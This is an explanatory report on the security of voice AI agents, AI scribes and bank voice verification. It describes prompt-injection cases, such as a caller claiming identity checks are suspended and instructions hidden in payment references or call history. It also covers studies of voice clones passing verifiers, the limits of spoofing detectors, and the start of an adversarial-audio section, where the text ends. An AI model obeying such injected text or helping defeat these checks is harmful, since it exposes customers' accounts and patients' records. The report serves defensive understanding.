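# Adversarial and security risks of voice AI systems in clinics and finance

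## How do voice AI systems work, and where can an attacker reach them?

Voice AI systems take speech as input and produce an answer, an action, a document or a decision about who is speaking. Three kinds matter in health care and finance. A voice agent holds a spoken conversation, usually by phone, and can act through connected software, for example by blocking a lost card or booking an appointment. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speaker verification compares a caller's voice with a voiceprint, a stored numerical model of how the real customer sounds.

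All of these systems accept sound from people the operator does not control, and the result can change an account or a patient's record, or determine whether the speaker is accepted as the customer. Their security therefore depends on who can put sound or text into them and what the systems can do with it.

### Three kinds of system in use

In July 2026 the National Bank of Greece put a voice agent named Sofia on its phone lines. According to Skai.gr's *Εθνική Τράπεζα*, a Greek-language news report, Sofia resets passwords for online and mobile banking, handles lost and stolen cards, and routes other calls to staff. The bank expects it to take about 130,000 calls a month, or about 23% of the total. It planned to add PIN reissue and card balances from September and bill payments later, while human staff keep the fraud line. Password resets are routine work for a call centre, but they are valuable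 to anyone impersonating a customer.

Alpha Bank, another Greek bank, gave its agent a narrower role. Callers say what they want in Greek or English, and the agent passes them to an adviser (Cyprus Mail, *Alpha Bank expands AI partnership with ElevenLabs for voice banking*, 2026). The bank is the only source for the promised time savings. An attacker who took over this agent could misdirect callers or tie up the line, but could not use it to reset a password.

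Scribes are already used at a large scale. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that Abridge's scribe is used in over 100 million conversations a year. Ambience Healthcare's scribe covered more than 3.5 million patient visits in its first year at Cleveland Clinic. Both figures appear to be the companies' own counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way* gives Stanford Health Care's own figures of 48% adoption among clinicians and over a million encounters.

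A smaller deployment is more useful for understanding how a scribe works because its developers published the design. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scribe and the version of it that Alberta Health Services, a Canadian public health system, runs for emergency physicians. The developers report that 198 physicians used it in 22,148 sessions between November 2024 and July 2025.

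Speaker verification is the oldest of these technologies in banking. A customer enrols by giving a voice sample, from which the software builds the voiceprint. On later calls, the software compares the new speech with that one voiceprint and produces a similarity score. Some systems need a fixed phrase. At the Irish bank AIB, the caller says "My Voice is my Password" instead of answering security questions, according to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, and HSBC's *Voice ID* describes a similar phrase that replaces digits from a security number. Others work on ordinary conversation. VietinBank, in Vietnam, checks the voice in the first seconds of a call and keeps checking until the end, according to Soha's *Tin vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng*.

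Banks' claims about voice security should be identified as their own. VietinBank says that nobody can copy a voice exactly, and AIB likens the voice to a fingerprint. HSBC UK (2021) reported that its Voice ID, which had 2.8 million active users, had prevented £249 million of fraud in one year. Outsiders cannot check that figure because only the bank can see failed fraud attempts.

### One call to a bank

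Suppose a customer, Anna, calls her bank to ask whether her salary has arrived and to send £400 to her landlord. The bank's voice agent works like the test agents in *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026). It checks her identity first and then handles her requests, using a database of profiles, balances and transactions for both steps.

The phone line carries whatever reaches the microphone, including Anna's voice, her radio, and anyone beside her telling her what to say. Phone networks also compress the sound. Callers can forge the number that appears on the bank's display, so it is weak evidence of who is calling.

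Next, speech recognition software turns the sound into text. Every later step depends on this text, so a small error can do a lot of damage. Jung and Choi (2026) point out in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* that one wrong character in a Korean transcript can change the speaker's question. In Anna's call, transcribing "fifty" as "fifteen" would also change the meaning.

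The text then goes to a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its input is one long document containing the bank's instructions, the conversation so far, and any data that other software has fetched. Its output is either a sentence for Anna or a tool call, a request for other software to do something.

The bank checks Anna's identity before providing any service. The agent may ask for a PIN or the answer to a security question, or separate software may compare her voice with her voiceprint. Security depends heavily on where the bank enforces the result. If the banking software refuses every balance request until the check has succeeded, the model cannot disclose the balance to an unverified caller, even by mistake. If the only barrier is an instruction telling the model to check first, a caller who gets the model to ignore that instruction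 bypasses the check.

After Anna passes the identity check, the model issues a tool call to look up recent transactions, then another with a payee and an amount. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting the agent to the database. In one, the agent reads the raw records, including the details it uses to verify callers. In the other, it sends queries to an intermediate layer and sees only the results, so it cannot read out Anna's security answers unless the layer returns them.

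Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound, and whoever is on the line hears Anna's balance. The agent may also announce a payment that the bank never made, so OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* tells developers to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions.

Finally, the bank stores the recording, the transcript and a log of the tool calls. It uses these to settle disputes, but they also put a sample of Anna's voice next to her personal details, which is useful to anyone who wants to impersonate her. If the bank feeds notes from old calls into new ones, the notes become input again. Li and colleagues describe false instructions placed in a conversation's history, which the agent later takes for genuine.

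### What the model receives: text or sound

Anna's call went through a cascaded pipeline, which converts speech to text, passes the text to a language model, and converts the model's reply to speech. OpenAI calls this design "chained" and recommends it to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. The bank can store the transcript, check it against policy before the model answers, and hold back the spoken reply until the answer is approved.

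This design discards everything in the voice except the words. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, explains that emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence the language model because only text passes from one component to the next. If Anna sounds frightened because a fraudster is coaching her through the transfer, the transcript does not show her fear.

An audio language model takes in sound directly instead of working from a transcript, which makes it faster and gives it access to acoustic detail that a transcript loses. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs. Some models cut the sound into discrete units and handle them like extra words in their vocabulary. Others convert it into continuous numerical features and place these alongside the representation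 of the text. Hybrid models do both.

How much that detail is worth depends on the task. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the difference a formula. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to the task. The "acoustic surplus" is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reveals about the answer and I(T; Y) how much the transcript does. For "has my salary arrived?" the surplus is close to zero, since the words are enough. For detecting sarcasm or distress it can be large. Billa adds a caution: a model can receive the sound and still answer mainly from the words that it recovers internally. Buying an audio language model does not guarantee that anything will notice Anna's fear.

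A cascade produces a transcript that the operator can check before the system makes a decision, although the transcript can itself contain hostile words. In an audio language model, sound directly reaches the component that makes decisions, and so does adversarial audio. This is sound that someone has altered by computation so that a model misinterprets it while people notice little or nothing. Adversarial audio can also fool the speech recogniser in a cascade, but its effects have to pass through a transcript that someone could check.

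OpenAI's GPT-Live now offers an alternative to these two designs. One model listens and speaks at the same time, while a separate backend does the reasoning and issues the tool calls. Developers who connect their own backend see its requests directly. The developer's application controls permissions and business records, so the bank still decides what the agent may do.

### One consultation and its note

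A scribe produces a document that other clinicians will trust. It has no caller to authenticate and, in its basic form, makes no payments. In an invented example, a man with chest pain visits an emergency department and mentions that he stopped taking his blood thinner two weeks ago. His daughter adds that he is allergic to penicillin.

The physician opens a session in an app and records the conversation. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, which follows one real patient's visit, reports that patients typically give spoken permission first and that the scribe records on a phone. The microphone picks up the man, his daughter and a loud voice behind the curtain alike.

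In the Alberta deployment, WhisperX transcribes the recording, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, running in a private cloud, drafts a note from the transcript. A template sets the form of the note, such as a full visit or a handover to the next shift. Physicians can write their own templates. Because the template is also part of the model's input, anyone able to edit a shared one could influence every note that uses it.

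When drafting a note, scribes also filter out small talk and sort the rest under headings such as history, examination and plan. In this example, if either transcription or drafting omits the word "stopped", the note will wrongly record that the man is taking a blood thinner.

The physician then reviews the draft. This review is the main defence against such errors, and it depends on a busy physician remembering the conversation well enough to spot a missing word. In Alberta, the physician copies the approved note into the electronic record by hand. Many commercial scribes connect to the record directly, which saves the copying but gives the scribe's software access to the hospital's systems, so a flaw in that software could affect more than one note.

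Once the text is in the record, it affects later prescriptions, and the patient may read it online. The audio can also be kept after the visit. Vaid and colleagues have more than 2,800 hours of recordings, which stay inside the health system's firewall. They regard the recordings as a research asset, but a thief would also find them valuable.

### Who can reach each step

The table sets out both journeys. "Third party" means someone other than the caller or the clinician using the system, and "insider" means a staff member with access. "Supplier" often means several firms. For example, ElevenLabs provides the technology for Alpha Bank's agent, and the bank's partners Barphone and SmartRep support the installation.

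| Step | Who can supply input or interfere | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank call** | | |
| Phone line | Caller; third party within earshot; phone company | Availability, if calls flood the line; privacy of the call |
| Transcription | Caller; third party through background sound; supplier of the speech software | Money, through a wrong amount or payee |
| Language model | Caller; third party whose text sits in the data it reads; insider who edits its instructions; model supplier | Money and records |
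| Identity check | Caller, with their own voice or a voice clone; third party who supplies stolen details; insider who changes the details on file; supplier of the verifier | Control of the account |
| Tool call | Anyone who can influence the model; insider who sets permissions; supplier of the connected software | Money and records |
| Spoken reply | Supplier of the speech software; third party whose text the agent reads out | Private data spoken to the wrong person |
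| Stored recording | Caller; insider; storage supplier | Records, including voice samples |
| **Consultation** | | |
| Recording | Patient; third party in the room; clinician; supplier of the app | Privacy; treatment |
| Transcription and draft | Everyone on the recording; insider who edits templates; model supplier | Treatment, through a wrong or missing fact |
| Clinician's review | Clinician | Treatment |
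| Patient record | Insider; supplier of the record system; third party who exploits a flaw in it | Treatment, records and availability |

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which may be to break availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the system by getting output that its rules forbid. For example, a false allergy in a clinical note is a loss of integrity, and an account balance read to a stranger is a loss of privacy.

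### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Several rows of the table depend on prompt injection, which is input that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor typed a database command into a form and the database carried it out. Programmers fixed this by passing commands and data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model receives the bank's rules, Anna's words and the text of her transactions as one sequence, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give some parts more weight, or mark other parts as data. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not fully separate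 instructions from data.

Injection is direct when it comes from the user, such as when a caller tells the bank's agent that new rules apply and the identity check is suspended. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce what its rules forbid, is also a direct attack.

Prompt injection is indirect when a third party plants the text or sound in data that the model will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's model recommends an interview. At a bank, an attacker could put an instruction in the reference line of a payment to a customer, and it could take effect when the customer asks about recent transactions. The customer may never learn of it. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for audio. Their indirect attacker controls only the audio data, such as a recording that the user uploads, does not know what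 the user will ask, and must keep the user from noticing the attack.

Whether a spoken prompt injection is direct or indirect can depend on the setting. A caller who speaks a hidden instruction to a bank's agent is its user, so the injection is direct. A scribe's user is the clinician, but nearly everything it processes is other people's speech. A patient who speaks a hidden instruction in front of it is a third party, so the injection is indirect.

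David C's rule of thumb for estimating the worst case is to imagine giving the attacker the model's tools. By that measure, the worst case for Alpha Bank's agent is a misrouted call, while for Sofia it includes a password reset. He borrows the security term "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

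### Attacks, failures and how to count them

An attack requires a person with a goal, unlike an ordinary failure, but both can cause the same harm. If Anna says "fifteen pounds" and the bank sends fifty, she loses the same amount whether a fraudster altered the sound or the line crackled. Invented text, meaning words in a note that nobody said, is usually an ordinary failure, and it can harm a patient just as sabotage can.

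Ordinary failures affect whoever happens to be calling, but an attacker can choose a target and keep trying. If a trick works on 1% of calls, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in n calls is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 calls. An error rate that a bank could tolerate in daily business may therefore be far too high against an attacker who can make many calls.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose researchers make 200 test calls, using 20 different scripts ten times each, and 12 calls succeed. The success rate per call is 6%, but if those 12 successes came from eight different scripts, the success rate per script is 40%. Li and colleagues count a whole conversation with a limited number of turns as one attempt, and use a language model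 to judge from the transcript whether the agent complied.

Verifiers and spoofing detectors need a different measure because they make two kinds of mistake. Spoofing detectors try to tell live speech from synthetic or replayed speech, while a verifier might score each call from 0 to 100 and be tested on 1,000 genuine customers and 1,000 impostors. With the pass mark at 60, this verifier rejects 10 customers (1%) and admits 80 impostors (8%). At 80, it rejects 90 customers (9%) and admits 8 impostors (0.8%). At 70, it rejects 30 customers and admits 30 impostors (3% each). The equal error rate is the rate at the pass mark where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, which is 3% in this example.

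A bank can choose a different threshold, and often would want to. Suppose 100,000 customers and 100 impostors call in a week. With a 3% error rate for both groups, the verifier admits three impostors and rejects 3,000 customers, so about 97% of rejected callers are genuine. A manager facing that many complaints has a strong reason to lower the threshold, which lets more impostors through. The error rate also depends on which impostors the test used. A verifier with a 3% error rate against strangers using their own voices may do far worse against clones of the customer's voice.

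## Can a cloned voice pass a bank's identity check?

A clone can pass some banks' checks some of the time. In February 2023 a reporter used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. In a laboratory study from January 2026, between 43% and 83% of clones got past a verifier set to admit one human impostor in 10,000. Banks rarely publish their tests, so it is much harder to estimate how often clones succeed against the systems they run today.

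### How the software reaches a decision

Speaker verification turns a recording into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and compares it with a vector on file. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, describe the usual design. A neural network, F, takes in speech and puts out a vector that depends as far as possible on who is speaking, and as little as possible on the words, the handset or the room. When Anna enrols, the bank stores t = F(her sample). When somebody calls as Anna, the software computes x = F(the new speech) and scores how close x is to t. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the usual score is

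s = x · t = x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + … + x_d t_d

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The caller passes if s reaches the threshold.

Real vectors often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Anna's stored vector is (0.6, 0.8). She calls with a cold, and her speech gives (0.96, 0.28), so her score is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80. Her sister's voice gives (1, 0) and scores 0.60. With the threshold at 0.70, Anna passes and her sister fails. A fraudster then plays a clone built from a clean recording of Anna, which gives (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.96. Any threshold high enough to reject the clone would also reject Anna's call.

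The operator usually picks the acceptance threshold. AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, a documentation page for Amazon's former Voice ID service, lists a threshold that could be set from 0 to 100, so two banks using the same product could have had very different security. Hwang and colleagues mention two common rules. One puts the threshold at the equal error rate, and the other where the combined cost of false acceptances and false rejections is lowest.

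A bank can work out that cost, as in this example with invented figures. The imaginary verifier described earlier admitted 8%, 3% or 0.8% of impostors, depending on the pass mark. In one week, 100,000 customers and 100 impostors call. Each wrongly rejected customer costs £5 in staff time, and each admitted impostor costs £5,000. The last column replaces the impostors with clones, of which 80, 70 or 60 get in.

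| Pass mark | Customers rejected | Weekly cost with 100 strangers | Weekly cost with 100 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | £45,000 | £405,000 |
| 70 | 3,000 | £30,000 | £365,000 |
| 80 | 9,000 | £49,000 | £345,000 |

The middle setting costs the least when strangers use their own voices, but every setting is ruinously expensive when attackers use cloned voices. Even the strictest setting turns away 9,000 customers a week and still admits 60 attackers.

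Clones do well because cloning software learns to reproduce the features that make a voice sound like a particular person, and the verifier measures those same features. A good clone of Anna's voice therefore produces a vector close to hers, which a stranger's voice would do only by chance. The verifier has no separate way to detect that a machine is talking. Microsoft told developers in *What is speaker recognition?* that its verification service was not intended to distinguish a live person from an imitation or a recording.

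Some systems, such as AIB's, check a fixed phrase as well as the voice. This stops a caller who has only an unrelated recording of the customer, but it does not stop a clone, which can speak any phrase. VietinBank checks the voice throughout the call, which is harder to defeat because the attacker has to keep the clone going through a live conversation.

### Open-source clones against a verifier

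*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) reports a study by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and WeBank, a Chinese online bank. They chose 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech and trained three open-source cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each person. Two of the programs, GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2, read typed text aloud in the target's voice, and the third, RVC, converts one person's speech into another's voice. Each program then produced 20 minutes of speech per target.

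| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The researchers set the verifier's threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. Even the least successful program got past the verifier at more than 4,000 times that rate.

Raising the verifier's threshold to 0.7 would have stopped only a little over half of the Bert-VITS2 clones. It would also have rejected many genuine speakers, because two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Hong and colleagues do not give the threshold they used as a number, but RVC's clones averaged 0.558 and slightly fewer than half passed, while GPT-SoVITS's averaged 0.598 and slightly more than half passed. If the scores spread evenly around their averages, the threshold lay between those two values.

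The paper's abstract overstates what was tested by referring to "commercial" verification systems. The method section describes a single verifier that the researchers trained themselves, using a well-known public design called ECAPA-TDNN and a public collection of speech. They name no commercial product. A bank's system might do better, since suppliers can train on phone calls and add other fraud checks, or it might do worse. The paper also does not report how many genuine speakers the verifier rejected at its chosen threshold.

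Twenty minutes of speech is also more than most strangers could collect from a voicemail greeting, although anyone who has recorded a podcast has published that much. Hong and colleagues say GPT-SoVITS needs only 30 seconds to two minutes, but they did not measure how well clones made from such short samples pass. The computing required is unlikely to put off a fraudster, because they estimate that a single consumer graphics card can train the models in under two hours.

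### Spoofing detectors and unfamiliar synthesis

Spoofing detectors are meant to catch fake voices that pass verification. Amazon's Voice ID gave operators a spoofing-risk score from 0 to 100. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* documents this score separately from the acceptance threshold. With both checks in place, a clone has to sound enough like the customer to pass verification and enough like a living person to get past the detector.

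Developers train a detector on labelled examples of real and fake speech. Synthesis programs leave small traces, such as breaks in the timing of the sound waves or slight distortions in the resonances of the voice, and the detector learns to recognize the traces in its examples. It may not recognize the traces left by a program released after it was trained.

Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speakers it had never heard, as long as the clones came from the three programs used in training. On speech from eight other synthesis systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. That second test used only 157 real and 169 synthetic recordings, and the detector judged about 39 of the real ones fake and 42 of the fakes real. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%, though even 18% is more than twenty times the original rate. Many of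 the fakes also came from systems available only as demonstrations, where developers have reason to show their best output.

Changing the language reduced accuracy much less. The same detector, trained on Mandarin, had error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) argues that more training data cannot close this gap. A detector has to cope with every combination of phone, room, compression method, accent, speaking style and synthesis program. In a hypothetical case with just 20 phones, 10 rooms, 5 compression methods and 50 synthesis programs, there are 50,000 combinations, and each new synthesis program adds another 1,000. Berisha and colleagues call the growing shortfall "coverage debt". Average performance is a poor measure of a detector's security because an attacker needs only one combination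 that it handles badly.

One reanalysis examined a strong detector's results on nine collections of real speech and more than 160 sets of synthetic speech released between 2019 and 2024. The detector made fairly few errors on synthetic speech from 2019 to 2022, but many more on synthetic speech from 2024. It also made more errors on meetings, interviews and social media clips than on people reading aloud, which is a problem for banks because their callers speak conversationally.

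The argument is persuasive about new synthesis programs but less so about conditions that developers can foresee. Background noise raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training with simulated noise reduced it to 2.55%. Developers cannot simulate a synthesis method that nobody has published. Berisha and colleagues also expect some errors to remain regardless of training, because the best synthetic speech and ordinary speech over a poor line increasingly overlap.

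### What a phone line does to detection

Traditional phone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and networks compress the sound further. Both can remove the traces that detectors use to identify cloned voices. *SONAR* (2025) describes a detector that relies on high-frequency traces and reports that filtering out those frequencies removed the useful signal. Retraining the detector on similarly filtered audio restored most of its accuracy.

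Compression can also make a detector mistake genuine speech for fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) examines neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress sound. Some developers had trained detectors using real speech passed through such codecs as convenient examples of fakes. These detectors were the most fragile when the researchers compressed the test recordings, because they had learned to treat traces of compression as signs of forgery. A genuine customer whose call passes through a similar codec would look suspicious to such a detector.

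Hong and colleagues' compression tests don't support their suggestion that their detector would be reliable in phone banking. Compression barely changed the detector's error rate, but they tested the music formats MP3 and OGG at 100 kilobits per second or more, which preserve far more of the sound than an ordinary phone call does.

The best evidence on phone calls comes from a Microsoft study, *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025), in which 80 people role-played legitimate and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre. They had scripts but improvised their conversations, and they used ten speech synthesis products between them. Some fed the clone directly into the call, and others played it to the phone through a loudspeaker. The recordings yielded 1,120 segments with synthetic speech and 1,143 without. The researchers used none of these for training.

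Delgado and colleagues set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech. The best all-round detector then caught 88.2% of the clones fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker, the simplest way to deliver them. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) had suggested that played-back clones would be easier to catch, because microphones can amplify the traces of synthesis. Delgado and colleagues' measurements count for more here because they come from phone calls.

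Their figures also show why banks should not choose a detector by its equal error rate alone. On one public test set, the same detector had an equal error rate of 3.8% but missed 33.8% of the fakes when false alarms were held to 1%.

Training detectors on synthetic speech that had passed through real phone calls improved detection more than switching to a much larger model. One small detector, trained on the full range of data, caught 89.4% of the clones fed directly into the call, slightly more than the larger model. However, Microsoft was in the voice authentication business, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the recordings are private.

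Podonos, which ranks audio deepfake detectors, has released two versions of its 4,524 test clips that imitate phone networks, so a public comparison of detectors on phone audio may follow. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one company's detector, reports that Podonos had published no results for these versions by November 2026. For now, a bank can learn little from a vendor's high rank on clean recordings about how well the detector would work on its phone line.

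### One million calls

Detectors also flag genuine callers. In *AUDDT* (2025), a set of tests for detectors, one widely used design labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after software had cleaned up the sound. Many headsets and calling apps process speech in similar ways. Even a far lower false alarm rate would flag many honest callers, because almost every caller is honest.

Suppose a bank receives one million calls, of which 100 use cloned voices. Its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. These numbers are invented, although the detector is slightly better than those that Delgado and colleagues tested. The detector flags 90 clones and misses ten. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Of the 10,089 flagged calls, only 90 are attacks, or about one in 112.

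The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of calls that come from clones, d the share of clones that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine calls that it flags, then

P(clone | flag) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Even if the detector caught every clone, attacks would still make up under 1% of flagged calls (100 of 10,099). Lowering the false alarm rate, f, to 0.01% would help far more, because the detector would then flag only about 100 genuine calls, and nearly half of all flags would be attacks. But it would also miss more clones, and the results from Delgado and colleagues do not cover a false alarm rate that low.

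At two minutes per call, staff would need 336 hours to check all 10,089 flagged calls and find the 90 attacks. After a hundred false alarms in a row, most people stop taking them seriously. A bank that blocked every flagged caller would turn away 111 customers for each clone it stopped.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 112. It can be much more useful when combined with other warning signs. Suppose that clones make up one in 100 of the callers who reset a password and then ask to pay someone new. A flag from the same detector raises the chance of an attack in this group to 48%, which easily justifies asking the flagged callers to confirm in the bank's app. Berisha and colleagues recommend using a detector this way, to trigger further checks rather than to decide alone whether to allow a payment.

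### What happened on real bank lines

Cox's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes the best-known test of a working bank system, though the test is now dated. Cox recorded about five minutes of his own speech and had ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company, clone his voice. Lloyds Bank's phone system rejected the clone several times but accepted it after some adjustments. The system had also asked for his date of birth, which he typed on the keypad, according to Futurism's *I couldn't believe it — it had worked*.

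A thief would have needed the date of birth too, but that is easy to find and customers cannot change it. Cox had some advantages, such as a willing target and clean recordings. His test proves that a clone could pass the check, but it gives no success rate. He used only a quarter as much speech as Hong and colleagues had for each person.

Privacy advocates responded by urging banks to drop voice authentication, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. BBC consumer reporter Shari Vahl later also got past bank checks with a clone of her own voice, as *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports. Such tests by reporters are one of the few ways the public learns about weaknesses in these systems.

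The survey by Kamel and colleagues, first released in August 2025, illustrates how thin the evidence is. The researchers searched academic databases, found 4,957 records and kept 86 studies. They found little peer-reviewed work on systems in use, because banks and call centres rarely publish their audits, so they relied partly on the press, market research and suppliers. They treat these sources as a guide to what banks have installed and which incidents people have reported, not as primary evidence of how well attacks work.

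The same survey nevertheless states that synthetic speech has defeated commercial banking systems in independent audits. Individual tests such as Cox's have shown this, but they do not establish how often an attack on a bank would succeed.

The survey gives more detail on how widely banks use voice authentication. It lists JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and TD Bank among the institutions that have it, and reports that Bank of Ireland invested €34 million in 2024 and that its voice identification handles about 11,000 calls a day. It also reports that colds, stress and poor phone lines cause systems to reject genuine customers, whom the bank then sends back to PINs and security questions. An attacker who fails the voice check may be sent to the same fallback, so the account is only as secure as the easier of the two checks.

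### Who still relies on voice, and who has stopped

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports his remark along with the views of bankers and analysts, who agreed that voice checks are vulnerable but did not want to give up biometrics. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank, in the United States, argued for combining something the customer knows, something they have and something they are.

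These positions are closer than they sound. "Fully defeated" is too strong if taken literally, since Lloyds' system rejected Cox's clone several times and more than half of the RVC clones failed in the Hong Kong study. But a criminal can call again. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 81% of the time. Repeated attempts with one clone are not independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a voiceprint alone is clearly not enough to protect a bank account, and Gill's layers do not depend on it alone.

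When VietinBank presented its voice check system in July 2026, it pointed out that criminals can use leaked personal details to answer security questions, and argued that a voice check stops them, according to Soha. This is a fair criticism of security questions, because a thief who has bought a list of names, birth dates and identity numbers but has no recording of the customer will find a voice check harder to pass.

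A cloned voice only has to score above the threshold to pass a bank's identity check, so it doesn't have to be an exact copy. VietinBank says its check deals with the problem completely because nobody can copy a voice exactly, but its case includes no error rates and no tests against clones.

Veridas, a Spanish supplier of voice biometrics, passed a laboratory test that required its software to block every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. The test covered only the most basic attacks, "level 1", so passing it is little evidence that the software would stop a determined attacker with current cloning software. Nuance, the Microsoft subsidiary that once dominated this market, prepared for unfamiliar synthesis methods by continually generating large amounts of synthetic speech and retraining its detectors on it, according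 to Biometric Update's *Synthetic voice biometrics are a shifty chorus of fraud*. Retraining shortens the time during which a new method goes unrecognised, but cannot reduce it to zero.

The large cloud providers have been leaving the voice biometrics market. Amazon closed Voice ID to new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the service's last day. AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) gives no reason beyond "careful consideration". Microsoft set 30 September 2025 as the end of speaker recognition in Azure, and its notice gives no reason either. Google removed references to Speaker ID from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (2025).

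It is less clear whether or when support will end for Gatekeeper, Nuance's product for call centres. In August 2025 Mitchell wrote that Microsoft had set no end date. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a competitor's advertisement, lists support as ending in December 2025 for the cloud version and June 2026 for the version on customers' own computers.

None of these companies said it was leaving because cloned voices had defeated its product. The explanations come from consultants. Matt Smallman, whom Mitchell interviewed, said that Amazon and Google had sold cheap products without the synthetic speech detection that top banks need, and that the growing risk to their reputations made it easier to leave. Simon Marchand told Biometric Update that Amazon lacked expertise and had invested too little. Amazon itself suggested two replacements, one-time PINs by text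 message and Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication, so it does not seem to have given up on the technology entirely.

Changing supplier also creates a risk. AWS told customers that they could not transfer enrolments to Pindrop and that callers would have to enrol again. During re-enrolment, the bank has to identify callers by some other means. An impostor who passes that check can register their own voice as Anna's and will pass all later voice checks without a clone.

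### Clones that deceive people

A fraudster can also bypass the bank's software by using a cloned voice to call the customer. Mitchell considers this the greatest danger that deepfakes currently pose to customers. For example, a caller might pose as an employee and persuade the customer to reveal a password or approve a payment. The cloned voice is never played to the bank's verifier, and if the customer then calls the bank to make the payment, the verifier receives the customer's real voice.

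Kamel and colleagues cite three large losses as evidence that voice authentication is vulnerable, but in the cases as they describe them, the clones deceived people and no verification software was involved. In 2019 fraudsters imitated the chief executive of a German company and persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000. In 2020 criminals used a cloned voice and forged emails to impersonate a company director, and took about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million after a video call with fake versions of several executives. The loss at Fideuram, an Italian private bank, was larger than any of these, at about €95 million, and also resulted from deceiving people.

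Heiding and colleagues' 2026 study of voice phishing, which is fraud by phone call, measured what people said they would be willing to do. Someone who considers a request calmly in a study may act differently when an apparent superior is demanding a transfer within the hour. It is also unclear whether some real incidents involved cloned voices. Google did not confirm that cloning was used in the calls that targeted Wall Street in 2026, and a caller with a convincing story may not need it.

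## Can altered sound take control of a voice model?

Altered sound has taken control of voice models in the laboratory. When Chen and colleagues tampered with recordings that users gave to audio language models, their attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the attacker's goal. The attack requires detailed knowledge of the model or a closely related one, and they delivered the sound as a digital file. There is much weaker evidence that such attacks work over a phone line or through the air in a room. None of the studies described below tested an attack on a real bank's voice agent or on an AI scribe during a real consultation.

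### The attacker's optimisation problem

Sound reaches a computer as a long list of numbers that track the signal from the microphone. Four seconds of speech might be 64,000 numbers. To make adversarial audio, an attacker changes many of them slightly and uses computation to choose the changes. The task is to find the δ that

minimises L(M(x + δ, c), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

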